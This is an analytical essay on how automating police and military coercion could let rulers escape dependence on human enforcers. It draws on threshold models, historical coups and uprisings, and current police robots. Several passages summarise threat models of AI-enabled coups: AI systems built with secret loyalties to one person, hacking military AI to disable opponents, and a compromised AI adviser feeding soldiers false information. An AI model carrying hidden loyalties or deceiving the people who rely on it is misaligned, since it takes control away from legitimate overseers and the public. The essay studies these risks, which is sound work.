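Gunitsky and Schneier argue that an autocrat who automates his state still depends on a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. The autocrat also can't judge their work, because it is too technical for him. He might see that a police commander has let a crowd through, but he probably couldn't tell whether an engineer had weakened a face-recognition system or the system had made a mistake.

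As an example, Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future version of the march on Moscow by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader who rebelled in 2023. Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening, but the later ruler gets his warnings from intercepted messages, camera feeds and reports sorted by software. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the data by a few hours or make a feed fail at the right moment. This would keep the ruler from seeing what was happening during an attack, and the engineers would not need to take part in the attack themselves.

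Sabotage requires far fewer people than refusal. Suppose 20 engineers run the system, any one of them could disable it, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning against the ruler. The chance that all 20 walk out is practically zero, but the chance that at least one turns is about 64%. A ruler would try to reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve every change or having other engineers check the work. Both precautions take time and staff, and the checkers would also be engineers who might turn against him.

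Russia has shown how much a state may concede to keep such people. According to Gunitsky, when IT specialists began to leave after February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to keep the whole pool of engineers because it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train new ones quickly. But a country at war also needs IT workers to keep its banks and phone networks running. The concessions therefore show that skilled people had leverage, but not how much of it came from their role in coercive systems.

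### When the indispensable people are foreigners

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems, so they will have to rent them from abroad. Gunitsky notes, for example, that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans, which puts American companies, subject to American law, in charge of the machinery.

Rulers have depended on foreigners before, as the Byzantine emperors did with their Varangian Guard. A ruler can pay and supervise guards recruited abroad, but a foreign supplier also has to answer to its own government. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A police force that depended on those models would have lost them regardless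 of what its own officers thought.

This kind of dependence could make a loss of capacity sudden, since one decision in Washington might remove a service that thousands of machines were using. A ruler could protect himself by keeping a weaker model on computers he controls. Losing the supplier would then worsen the machines' performance without stopping them.

### Could machines maintain themselves?

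The argument about engineers holds only while the machines need them. Gunitsky writes that AI systems don't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. The danger Forethought describes, a coup that needs no human supporters, would seem to require AI systems that run themselves. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, the last human bottleneck might disappear, and *L* would fall from 1 to 0, as the threshold view describes.

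Maintenance, however, involves many different jobs. AI might learn to rewrite its own code and retrain itself years before robots could replace a broken motor or repair a power line. A ruler who had automated all his software work might still need electricians, lorry drivers and parts from foreign factories. Any of these could be a bottleneck. But many of the jobs also exist in ordinary industry, so he could hire from a very large pool of workers, most of whom would never see what the machines did.

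Refusing to maintain a machine also takes time to have an effect, because robots keep working until they break, whereas a crowd can get through within minutes if riot police put down their shields. Suppose an unserviced fleet loses 2% of its remaining capacity each day, leaving 94% after three days and about 55% after thirty. If all the human enforcers were maintenance workers, the regime could not survive without them, but their refusal would barely weaken it on the day it fired on a crowd. *L* would be only 0.06 for an uprising that lasted three days but practically 1 over a year.

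Engineers can avoid this delay if they can switch the system off, so a ruler has good reason to take that ability away. He might give the controls to a few trusted officers or use software that blocks unauthorised commands. If he succeeds, the engineers can still withhold their labour but can no longer stop the machines quickly.

Their influence might even outlast their jobs. Forethought warns that somebody could build an AI system with a secret loyalty to one person or group, and that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few such systems. It considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially where they have replaced their own employees with AI systems loyal only to them. A ruler who dismissed his engineers might therefore still be vulnerable to a secret loyalty that they or their employer had built in earlier. But this would give the public leverage only if the people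 who hid the loyalty were on its side.

### Engineers' leverage and the public's

The Praetorian Guard could make and unmake emperors, but ordinary Romans got little from it. When the guard sold the throne in AD 193, it kept the money. Indispensable engineers could also use their leverage only for themselves. Russia's concessions to its IT workers, such as cheap mortgages and exemption from the war, mostly benefited those workers alone. A state that excuses one group from mobilisation has to find its soldiers among everybody else, so the exemption may have made other people more likely to be called up.

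The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts an extreme version of this. The most effective countries would organise themselves around tens or hundreds of powerful people in technology, who would motivate thousands or tens of thousands of exceptionally skilled AI engineers. The rest of the population would be constantly watched and manipulated, and would at best make the government look legitimate. This is speculation, but it is consistent with a high *L*, because the engineers could bring down the state within hours even though the public had no leverage over it.

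A ruler who needs only a few people can keep them loyal largely with money. If he needs 20 engineers, paying each of them $5 million a year would cost $100 million, a third of the cost of 10,000 police officers at $30,000 each. He can also watch 20 people closely and house their families in a guarded compound. He may not have to improve life for anyone else to keep them content, whereas 10,000 officers have parents and cousins in every town who can complain to them about prices or corruption.

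The engineers might still refuse on the public's behalf. Some of them will have marched in protests as students, or have friends in prison, and their skills can make it easier to find work abroad. If Gunitsky is right that a regime has to retain the whole pool of talent, it must also worry about the views of many more people than the few who run its systems. That gives the public some influence over the people the ruler needs, but much less than when he depends on an army of conscripts, and less still if he can hire abroad or automate more of the maintenance. *L* could stay at 1 throughout, even as the people able to refuse had less and less in common with the public.

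## How leverage could collapse before automation is complete

A ruler rarely needs all the force he has. If he has 10,000 officers and 3,000 can clear a square, he can clear it even if the other 7,000 refuse. Sufficient force, *R*, is the fraction of full coercive capacity that a ruler needs to win a given confrontation. Once machines alone can supply that fraction, he wins even if every human enforcer refuses. *L* may be high at that point, but he doesn't need the capacity he would lose.

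Popular leverage could also collapse before machines can win a fight without human forces. When soldiers or police refuse orders, they threaten a ruler mainly if the refusal spreads, and a few machines in key positions might stop it from spreading.

### Small forces that took power

Forethought argues that AI-controlled forces can create a serious risk of a coup before a military is wholly automated, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other units from intervening. A footnote cites three cases from Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

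The cases look weaker as evidence given what happened next. The Gabonese coup took place in February 1964 (the footnote gives 1963), and French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days. In Dahomey, the army handed the presidency to a civilian the following summer. Only Jerry Rawlings in Ghana kept power for long, staying for 19 years, but he had already governed briefly in 1979 and was popular with ordinary soldiers.

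Holding down a hostile country takes far more people. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation found in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that the British needed about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 inhabitants in Northern Ireland. At that ratio, Ghana, with 11 million people, would have needed 220,000. Most rulers don't face an insurgency. Ordinary policing might take two or three officers per 1,000, but even that would have meant more than 20,000 in Ghana.

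Ten soldiers could take Ghana because most of the army didn't fight them. Forethought's footnote lists reasons other units might stay out of a coup, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, belief that the coup is popular, confusion, and inertia. *R* was tiny in these coups because of how people behaved, and they might behave differently towards machines. An officer who won't fire on fellow soldiers may be willing to fire on robots, but he may also stay out because he thinks he has no chance against them.

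A plotter could also reduce the force he needs by disabling his opponents' weapons. Forethought describes a coup by hacking, in which the attacker shuts down some military AI systems and takes control of others. It adds that a head of state with too much authority over such systems might be able to stop them from intervening, even if he couldn't make them fight for him. Human soldiers who wanted to defend the constitution might then find that their equipment didn't work.

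These scenarios mostly concern someone trying to seize power, whereas popular leverage constrains a ruler who already has it. That ruler has to deal with whatever the public does next. A small force might be enough for a march in one city, but a general strike in every port and railway depot would require a much larger one. *R* therefore varies with the confrontation and isn't fixed for a country.

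### Where the tipping point falls

Suppose *R* is 0.3, so the ruler wins if he can use 30% of his full capacity. If the work of humans and machines simply adds up, machines are enough on their own once they do 30% of the work. If machines depend on people, that share, *a*, has to be higher. In the constant-elasticity formula, machines alone provide *a*^(1/ρ) of full capacity, so they are enough once *a* reaches *R*^ρ. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the tipping point is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55. When σ is 1 or less, machines alone achieve nothing until *a* reaches 1.

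The table gives the automated share at which machines can win without any help from people, for this and three other confrontations.

| Sufficient force (*R*) | Fully interchangeable (additive case) | σ = 2 | σ = 1.1 | σ of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

When *R* is 0.3, *L* is 0.7 at the tipping point in each of the first three columns. If everybody refused at that point, the ruler would lose 70% of his capacity and still win. Just before it, a general refusal would have beaten him. A few more of the same drones could carry him past the tipping point, without any abrupt change in the machines.

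The additive case also shows that a national average may reveal little. A ruler could automate 5% of his coercive work by building one drone force for the capital, and that might be enough for any confrontation with an *R* of 0.05. The force might not even appear in the official figures. One of Forethought's four routes to a coup with military AI is a rapid, secret build-up of military machines, possibly by a head of state who abuses procurement procedures to create a personal guard. It is the only route that doesn't require the state's own armed forces to have deployed such systems already.

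### How few people a ruler would need

The last column of the table applies only if every enforcer refuses. If σ is 0.5 and the enforcers who stay can do the work of those who leave, a ruler who needs 30% of his capacity can maintain it with fewer and fewer loyal enforcers as automation proceeds.

Suppose he starts with 10,000 enforcers and the number of human posts falls proportionally as the automated share rises. With no machines, he needs 3,000 of the 10,000 to obey. When machines do half the work, he needs about 880 of the remaining 5,000. At an automated share of 0.8 he needs about 160 of 2,000, and at 0.95 he needs about 10 of 500. *L* stays at 1 throughout and this curve has no tipping point, but finding 10 loyal people is much easier than finding 3,000.

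The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports on a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. His main concern is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

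Popular leverage could collapse while some enforcers are still human. If a drone army has only 20 operators, their commander might have picked all of them for their loyalty.

Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself, while professionally trained humans are more likely to object. His example is about full automation of one force, so it doesn't settle what partial automation of that force would do. But one fully automated force could be a small part of a country's coercive apparatus. If it were large enough to win the confrontations that matter, popular leverage could collapse even while the rest of the army was still human.

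Amodei also expects AI to confer enormous power suddenly, and perhaps in secret. He is describing how quickly this would happen, and he doesn't propose a tipping point in *a*.

### Sharp thresholds and a smooth average

Nobody knows in advance how much force a ruler will need. The enforcers are decisive whenever *R* exceeds *a*^(1/ρ), the capacity that machines provide alone. If *R* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of that is 1 − *a*^(1/ρ), which equals *L* when σ is above 1. When σ is 2, the enforcers have a 75% chance of being decisive if machines do half the work, and a 36% chance if they do 80% of it. So although each confrontation has a sharp threshold, the enforcers' chance of being decisive falls gradually as machines do more of the work.

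One interpretation is that a ruler faces many different confrontations. Ten of them might range from a strike at one factory to a national uprising, with *R* at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If σ is 2, machines alone can win one when *a* is 0.3, three when it is 0.55, six when it is 0.8 and eight when it is 0.9. The public loses leverage over the ruler one kind of protest at a time, starting with the smallest. This is close to the gradual view, although each loss is abrupt.

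However, the losses may not be independent. Large uprisings often grow out of small protests, as in Leipzig, where the march of 9 October followed a much smaller one a week earlier. A ruler whose machines can reliably break up a march of 5,000 may never face one of 70,000. In that case, his tipping point for small protests, which comes sooner, matters more than his tipping point for large ones.

The other interpretation is that only one confrontation matters and people don't know its *R*. Suppose it is an uprising with a true *R* of 0.6. If σ is 2, the public keeps its leverage in that uprising until machines do about 77% of the work, then loses it all at once. The smooth curve describes what an observer should believe before the uprising, so a value of 36% is the probability that human enforcers will decide the outcome, not their share of the influence over it. Anyone who looks only at the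 average could mistake a sudden loss of leverage at an unknown level of automation for a gradual decline.

The smoothness also depends on assuming that *R* is spread evenly, which reflects ignorance about real confrontations rather than evidence. If *R* always lay between 0.25 and 0.35, then with σ at 2 the public would go from full leverage to none as the automated share rose from 0.50 to 0.59. Averaging over *R* also doesn't remove the late, steep fall at a σ of 1.1, because the averaged curve is the same as the curve for *L*.

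A ruler doesn't know *R* either, and this may restrain him for a while. If σ is 2 and he considers every value of *R* equally likely, he has to wait until *a* reaches 0.95 to be 90% sure that his machines could win without people. A ruler who is about to lose power anyway might accept even odds and move when *a* is only about 0.71.

### How one refusal leads to another

The discussion so far has assumed a given number of refusals. In practice, whether one soldier refuses depends on what others do, because it is much safer to be the fiftieth mutineer than the first. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of such behaviour in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

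Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in a third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single broken window. A newspaper would report a mass riot in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

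The same chain reaction could happen in an army unit. Suppose 100 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for the number of others who must refuse first. All 100 refuse. Now suppose a machine that never refuses replaces the soldier with threshold 1. The soldier with threshold 0 still refuses, but the soldier with threshold 2 sees only one refusal, so the remaining 98 soldiers obey. If the machine replaces the soldier with threshold 99 instead, the other 99 all refuse.

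In both cases the automated share is 0.01 and the ruler would lose at least 99% of his capacity if everyone refused. The cases differ in how likely a general refusal is, which *L* doesn't measure. One machine can change a general refusal from certain to impossible.

The ruler can benefit without knowing any soldier's threshold. Replacing the soldier with threshold *k* leaves exactly *k* refusals, so one machine in a random post leaves about 50 refusals on average. Three machines in random posts leave an average of 24, and nine leave an average of 9. In this unit, most of the public's leverage would be gone before machines had done a tenth of the work, far earlier than the elasticities suggest.

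But this chain is unusually fragile, since each link is a single person. Suppose the 100 soldiers come in pairs instead, two with a threshold of 0, two with 1, and so on up to two with 49. The ruler can replace one soldier from each pair with a machine, and the other 50 still all refuse, so the damage to the chain doesn't show. If the fifty-first machine then replaces the remaining soldier with threshold 1, refusals drop from 50 to 1.

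Granovetter found similar jumps in crowds whose thresholds didn't form such a neat chain. In one calculation, the thresholds of 100 people followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds were spread, was below about 12, only about six people ended up acting. When it was slightly above that, almost everyone did. A ruler could therefore prevent a mutiny by making his force more uniform, even if the average soldier was as sympathetic to the protesters as before. Automation would give him a chance to do this if he could choose which soldiers to keep.

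### Which posts matter

A soldier has good reason to hide his threshold, and may not know it himself until the order comes. The economist Timur Kuran argued that this is part of why revolutions so often surprise people. A ruler who tried to replace the two or three soldiers who would start a mutiny would therefore probably pick some of the wrong ones.

The ruler might still, by accident, automate the posts where a cascade of refusals would start. The officers most likely to refuse early may be those who face the crowd at a barricade and recognise people in it. Their jobs are also dangerous, which is an ordinary safety reason to automate them first. A guard at a fuel depot ten miles away might sympathise just as much, but nobody asks him to shoot anyone and few colleagues would see him refuse. The cascade can probably still start at the barricade if the ruler automates only the depot, but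 if he automates the barricade, the guard may never hear of anyone refusing.

Machines that carry messages could have a similar effect without replacing any soldiers. Suppose the 100 soldiers with thresholds from 0 to 99 work in ten separate control rooms, and software shows each room only what its own ten members have done. If the soldiers with the ten lowest thresholds are all in one room, those ten refuse and nobody else does. If there is one of them in each room, only the soldier with threshold 0 refuses.

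Software could also give soldiers false information. Forethought describes a scenario in which most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. In Granovetter's terms, a soldier who would have resisted after seeing five others do so believes that nobody is resisting. Plotters have long tried to create this impression by seizing the radio station, but soldiers could still phone a friend in another barracks to check. That would be harder if the same system also handled their calls.

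Much depends on whether soldiers respond to the number of refusals or the proportion. In the examples they respond to the number, so removing people from the middle of the chain breaks it. Suppose instead that each of 100 soldiers refuses once a certain proportion of the human soldiers have refused, with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. Machines then replace every second soldier, leaving 50 people with thresholds of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on up to 98%. The first refusal is 2% of the 50, which is enough for the next soldier to refuse. Each further refusal adds another 2%, so all 50 eventually refuse.

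When the main risk is punishment, soldiers deciding whether to join a mutiny seem more likely to consider the number of mutineers, since a ruler can jail five more easily than 500. The proportion may matter more when soldiers want to know what their comrades think is right. If machines can also arrest mutineers, soldiers have another reason to be afraid, and their thresholds for joining may rise as the machines arrive.

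The two mechanisms can reinforce each other. Suppose human and machine work add together, *R* is 0.3 and machines do 20% of the work. The ruler then needs only one in eight of his remaining enforcers to obey. A soldier who expects at least that many to stay loyal will conclude that a mutiny is certain to fail, so he has little reason to join one even if he hates the order. If most soldiers reason like this, refusals could stop and leverage disappear when machines do 20% of the work, although the machines couldn't win alone until they did 30%.

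### When replacement provokes refusal

Enforcers who see machines taking their colleagues' jobs may become more willing to refuse orders, which would lower the thresholds assumed so far to be fixed or rising. They have less to lose if they expect to be dismissed anyway, and they may resent a ruler who plainly doesn't trust them.

Very little resentment could undo the effect of a machine. In the unit where a machine replaced the soldier with threshold 1, only one soldier refused. If the replacement angers the others enough to lower each of their thresholds by one, the soldier who needed to see two refusals now needs to see only one. The chain is complete again, and all 99 remaining soldiers refuse. If the ruler replaces the ten soldiers with thresholds from 1 to 10, the others' thresholds have to fall by ten to restore the chain. In this model, the outcome depends on whether each machine lowers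 the remaining thresholds by at least one, and there is no evidence on whether it would.

Rulers have faced this problem before with human replacements. De Bruin, whose book supplied the three small coups, found that when rulers set up rival armed forces to guard against their own armies, coup attempts became more likely to fail, but creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard separate from the regular army and treated it better. Resentment of the guard was among the grievances of the officers who overthrew him in 1966. An army that had to share its budget with a drone force under the ruler's personal command might see it as a similar rival.

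Soldiers might resent machines more or less than they would a presidential guard. A new guard hires people, perhaps including the soldiers' relatives, while a drone force could leave no jobs at all. But soldiers may welcome robots that take over dangerous patrols, at least while their own pay is safe. The Chinese officials who forced the retreat of Zero Trust objected to being monitored, so it is hard to tell from their case how police officers would react to being replaced.

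Officers' anger also has the most effect early on. When a ruler announces a robot police force, he still depends on the officers it will replace, and they have a reason to use their leverage before they lose it. He could avoid that by hiding the programme, but a force that patrols the streets can't stay hidden for long. Or he could promise that nobody will lose a job and stop recruiting. If officers serve for 25 years and leave at an even rate, about 4% would leave each year, so machines would take more than seven years to fill 30% of the posts without dismissals.

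## What past uprisings and present automation show

Nearly all the evidence on refusal comes from uprisings in which people did almost all of the coercive work. It shows how much refusal matters before automation begins and gives a few clues about how popular leverage changes in the early stages of automation.

### A century of campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) that major nonviolent campaigns against states succeeded 53% of the time between 1900 and 2006, compared with 26% for violent ones. They counted only sustained, organised campaigns with a definite goal, and judged success by comparing that goal with what the state later did. One of their explanations is that soldiers and officials shift their loyalty more readily towards people who aren't trying to kill them. A government that shoots at an unarmed crowd can also turn bystanders and some of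 its own supporters against it.

According to E-International Relations' review of their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, defection by security forces raises a campaign's probability of success by 60%. This could mean a relative increase, which would raise a 30% chance to 48%, or an increase of 60 percentage points, which would raise it to 90%. According to Levine's notes on the book, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved such defections.

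Forces may also defect because a regime is already losing. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises a 2020 study by Dworschak, in which security forces "bandwagon" with an uprising if they expect it to win. This could badly distort the figures. Suppose defection has no effect, and 50 of 100 campaigns are going to win anyway. Soldiers can usually tell which, so they defect in 40 of the winning campaigns and only 5 of the losing ones. Campaigns with defections would then succeed 89% of the time and those without 18%.

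Real defections surely have some effect, since a ruler can't use an army that has gone home. In *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution*, Apolte argues that a regime can survive even intense protests as long as its security chiefs stay loyal. Many regimes have collapsed without a coup, but in his case studies of such collapses, the chiefs had passively abandoned the ruler. In his model, mass protest helps the chiefs coordinate their defection.

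Researchers also disagree about how much nonviolence encourages defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. After separating these kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns.

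This distinction matters for automation because machines can replace the labour of soldiers who stay in their barracks. Soldiers who change sides also bring weapons and training to the opposition, so the ruler needs more force than before. *L* leaves out this extra need because it counts only the capacity he loses. If nonviolent campaigns mostly cause shirking and withdrawn support, they depend on the kind of disloyalty that machines could most directly offset.

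Nonviolent campaigns have done worse in recent years. Chenoweth wrote in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010. Digital surveillance spread during the same period, so the decline seems to fit the gradual view. But violent campaigns also did much worse, and average peak participation in nonviolent ones fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Smaller crowds could explain much of the decline even if enforcers were as willing to refuse orders as ever, though fear of surveillance may be one reason the crowds shrank.

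### Bangladesh, Madagascar and Iran

In July 2024, student protests in Bangladesh over government job quotas grew into a campaign to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The security forces shot at protesters for weeks, and the United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. On the night of 4 August, according to Reuters, the army chief met his generals and decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Hasina fled the next day.

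The police had obeyed, but they were not enough without the army. Suppose, for illustration, that the army made up 40% of Hasina's coercive capacity and she needed 80% of the total to stay in power. The army's refusal left her with 60%. If human and machine capacity simply add up, a drone force half as capable as the army would have kept her in power, while a slightly weaker one would have made no difference. A threshold could work this way in an otherwise ordinary uprising, but Bangladesh had no such force, so the case is not a test of this idea.

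Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, lost power in October 2025 after weeks of protests that began over water and electricity cuts. An army unit, CAPSAT, urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the capital. Three days later its colonel announced that the military was taking control. CAPSAT handles personnel, administration and technical services, so its role shows that refusal can start in support units as well as among the troops facing protesters. An army might automate those support jobs early. CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so it had considerable leverage over presidents, but it is less clear how much of that leverage belonged to the public.

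In January 2026, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest demonstrations since 1979. Iran's forces obeyed orders, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The article says that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government had already installed AI street cameras to detect women breaking the dress code, but women kept defying it. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the regime still needed people to fire on the protesters.

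People did almost all of the coercive work in all three countries, so *L* must have been close to 1 in each. The outcomes differed because the forces in Bangladesh and Madagascar refused and those in Iran did not. Iran fits the bottleneck argument, since surveillance had not replaced force there. But it also fits the gradual view, which would predict that a country with so little automation depends heavily on human enforcers.

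In their introduction to *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Joshi and her co-editor Steven Feldstein say that protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced out the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal. But in Bangladesh at least, the protests were not enough to remove Hasina while the army still supported her.

### Surveillance and unrest in China

Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems at different times. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matched records of these purchases with data on local unrest. They found that unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison would mislead, because the places with the most cameras would also be the places with the most unrest. They therefore compared the effect of good weather, when people are more likely to protest, and found that it produced less additional unrest in places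 that had already bought more facial recognition.

This is some of the best evidence that partial automation weakens the public, and in that respect it fits the gradual view. But it concerns how often people protest, not how willing the police are to refuse orders.

Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance and found that they cut public goods afterward. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold view in which little changes until late. But surveillance also increased public security spending and arrests of political activists, which may have made the state more dependent on the police.

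The national trend looks less favourable to the government. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite China Dissent Monitor counts in which incidents of public dissent kept rising as digital control deepened. They accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent. The rising count is compatible with the facial-recognition study. If grievances would have raised protests from 100 to 150 but surveillance held them to 120, both findings would be right. A rising national count therefore can't show that surveillance has failed, and it offers little evidence about whether the police would refuse orders.

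Carrozza and colleagues also describe how many people the system still employs. Neighbourhood committees, local party officials, community police stations and surveillance staff all help to control the population. China is probably the best place to study the effects of automated surveillance, but a study of its cameras measures what they add to this large human organisation. A government elsewhere could buy the cameras without having such an organisation. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help such governments most, because they can buy as a package what China took decades to build. They could then quickly raise the automated share of their coercion.

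During the pandemic, China's health codes restricted people's movement as well as monitoring them. Software gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could decide whether they could travel or even leave home. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them from travelling to a protest. A few officials could therefore restrict many people without sending anyone to arrest them. People at stations and building entrances still had to turn back anyone whose phone showed red, but they had to do much less than an arresting officer and probably knew much less about the reason.

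Protests against lockdowns spread across several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters. The codes could stop individual travellers but had failed to contain a mass protest, which suggests that their usefulness depended on how much force a confrontation required. But economic strain also pushed the government to end the lockdowns, so the reversal can't be attributed to popular leverage alone.

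Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score worldwide on a scale of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. The scale covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so it is broader than the automation of coercion. A government that shuts down the internet during a protest would raise its score without replacing any police. The scores show that digital repression has spread, but they don't measure how much leverage the public lost as a result.

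### What police machines do now

In August 2026, a robot was directing traffic at a busy intersection in Hangzhou. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that it can spot cyclists without helmets and issue polite warnings, but it has no gun and no power to arrest. It is part of a pilot scheme to automate some of the most repetitive traffic duties. This might free officers to police protests.

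Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, bought robot dogs in September. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found the order in a federal contract record. ICE placed the $1,304,296 order without seeking competing bids. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* reports that the order covers four robots and accessories, including sensors for radiation and toxic gas. ICE says the robots will explore smuggling tunnels and other dangerous places.

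An arm on the robot will also let officers see on top of closets and bunk beds, which sounds more like searching a home than a tunnel. The manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, denies that the robots will support detentions or deportations. In NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026), ICE says that the robots don't replace officers or human judgement. Washington Examiner's *ICE buying robot dogs to help in Trump immigration enforcement operations* reports that ICE is adding 10,000 deportation officers, which supports the claim about not replacing officers. Four remotely operated robots will barely change how much of ICE's work is automated.

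Some Chinese police robots do more on their own. The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* describes a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. The Chinese company Nexwise designed it to respond to more than 200 situations without instructions, and has sold its devices to 30 cities. The net can restrain a suspect, but somebody still has to remove it and take him to a cell. A man with a knife is also easier to recognise than a strike organiser, and companies are likely to choose situations their products handle well when they demonstrate them at trade fairs.

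Zhao (2026) reported in *Robotic dog plays officer*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, that the same fair also included drones that take off, patrol and land by themselves. In October, the same paper published *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum*, in which Fan and Sun (2026) reported on robot dogs with firearms. They wrote that some of the equipment on show was already in operational use, though that may not include the armed robots. A representative of the People's Armed Police's engineering university told them that such systems cost less and can work in coordinated swarms.

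Police forces mostly give ordinary reasons for buying these machines, such as safety or relief from dull work. Hong Kong's police commissioner is testing robot dogs at station cells, but he says automation cannot replace human officers (Ma, *Hong Kong police chief vows technology push*). He has reasons to reassure his staff, so this is weak evidence about his long-term plans. But it fits the pattern of current purchases, in which machines watch, warn and inspect while people still apply most of the force.

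Armies at war are automating faster than police forces. Ukraine planned to deploy 25,000 more ground robots in the first half of 2026, and its defence minister wants robots to handle all front-line logistics, according to TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots*. Carrying ammunition under fire differs from arresting a protester, but a ruler could buy robots for policing from the same industry. The low level of police automation today therefore doesn't guarantee that it will rise slowly.

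### A Chinese scenario for riot control without police

Researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force responsible for much of China's internal security, have described how machines might put down a riot with no officer on the scene. Their 2026 paper, led by Du Bo and published in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*, presents a scenario. It does not report a deployment or show that the machines could do what it describes.

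Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* describes a scenario in which rumours of a military coup bring a crowd to the central square of a large city, and the crowd tries to attack government buildings. The city appears to stand for Taipei after China has taken control of Taiwan. Machines respond in four phases. Reconnaissance drones scan the crowd for agitators, while other machines block the roads. A third group broadcasts messages and jams communications so that nobody in the square can spread the news online. Drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs then seize the agitators with nets and tasers, and everyone else goes home.

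The accounts differ about what people would still do. According to Il Giornale, human supervisors stay off site and set ethical limits for the machines without giving tactical orders. According to TechRadar, a person would still decide on each arrest remotely. The difference could matter greatly for leverage. If the machines need approval for every arrest, a handful of supervisors could stop all the arrests by refusing. If they need only limits set at the start, a supervisor who changed his mind during the operation might be unable to stop it without an off switch.

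The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that some security experts think such methods could help the authorities avoid bloodshed and politically damaging crackdowns. That would weaken one of the mechanisms in Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation, because a crowd that goes home after a few people are caught in nets gives bystanders less reason to turn against the government. A massacre by machines might provoke as much anger as one by soldiers, but fewer members of the security forces would have to choose whether to take part.

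The scenario also leaves out several difficulties. A Beijing expert quoted in Kyunghyang Shinmun warns that the machines could misidentify and harm innocent people, and that attackers could hack the central AI system or its communications. Il Giornale mentions the problem of telling a violent agitator from a panicking passer-by in a dense crowd. The four phases end with arrests and a crowd that disperses by itself. If the crowd stayed, or protests resumed the next day in five other cities, the authorities would need more machines or the police.

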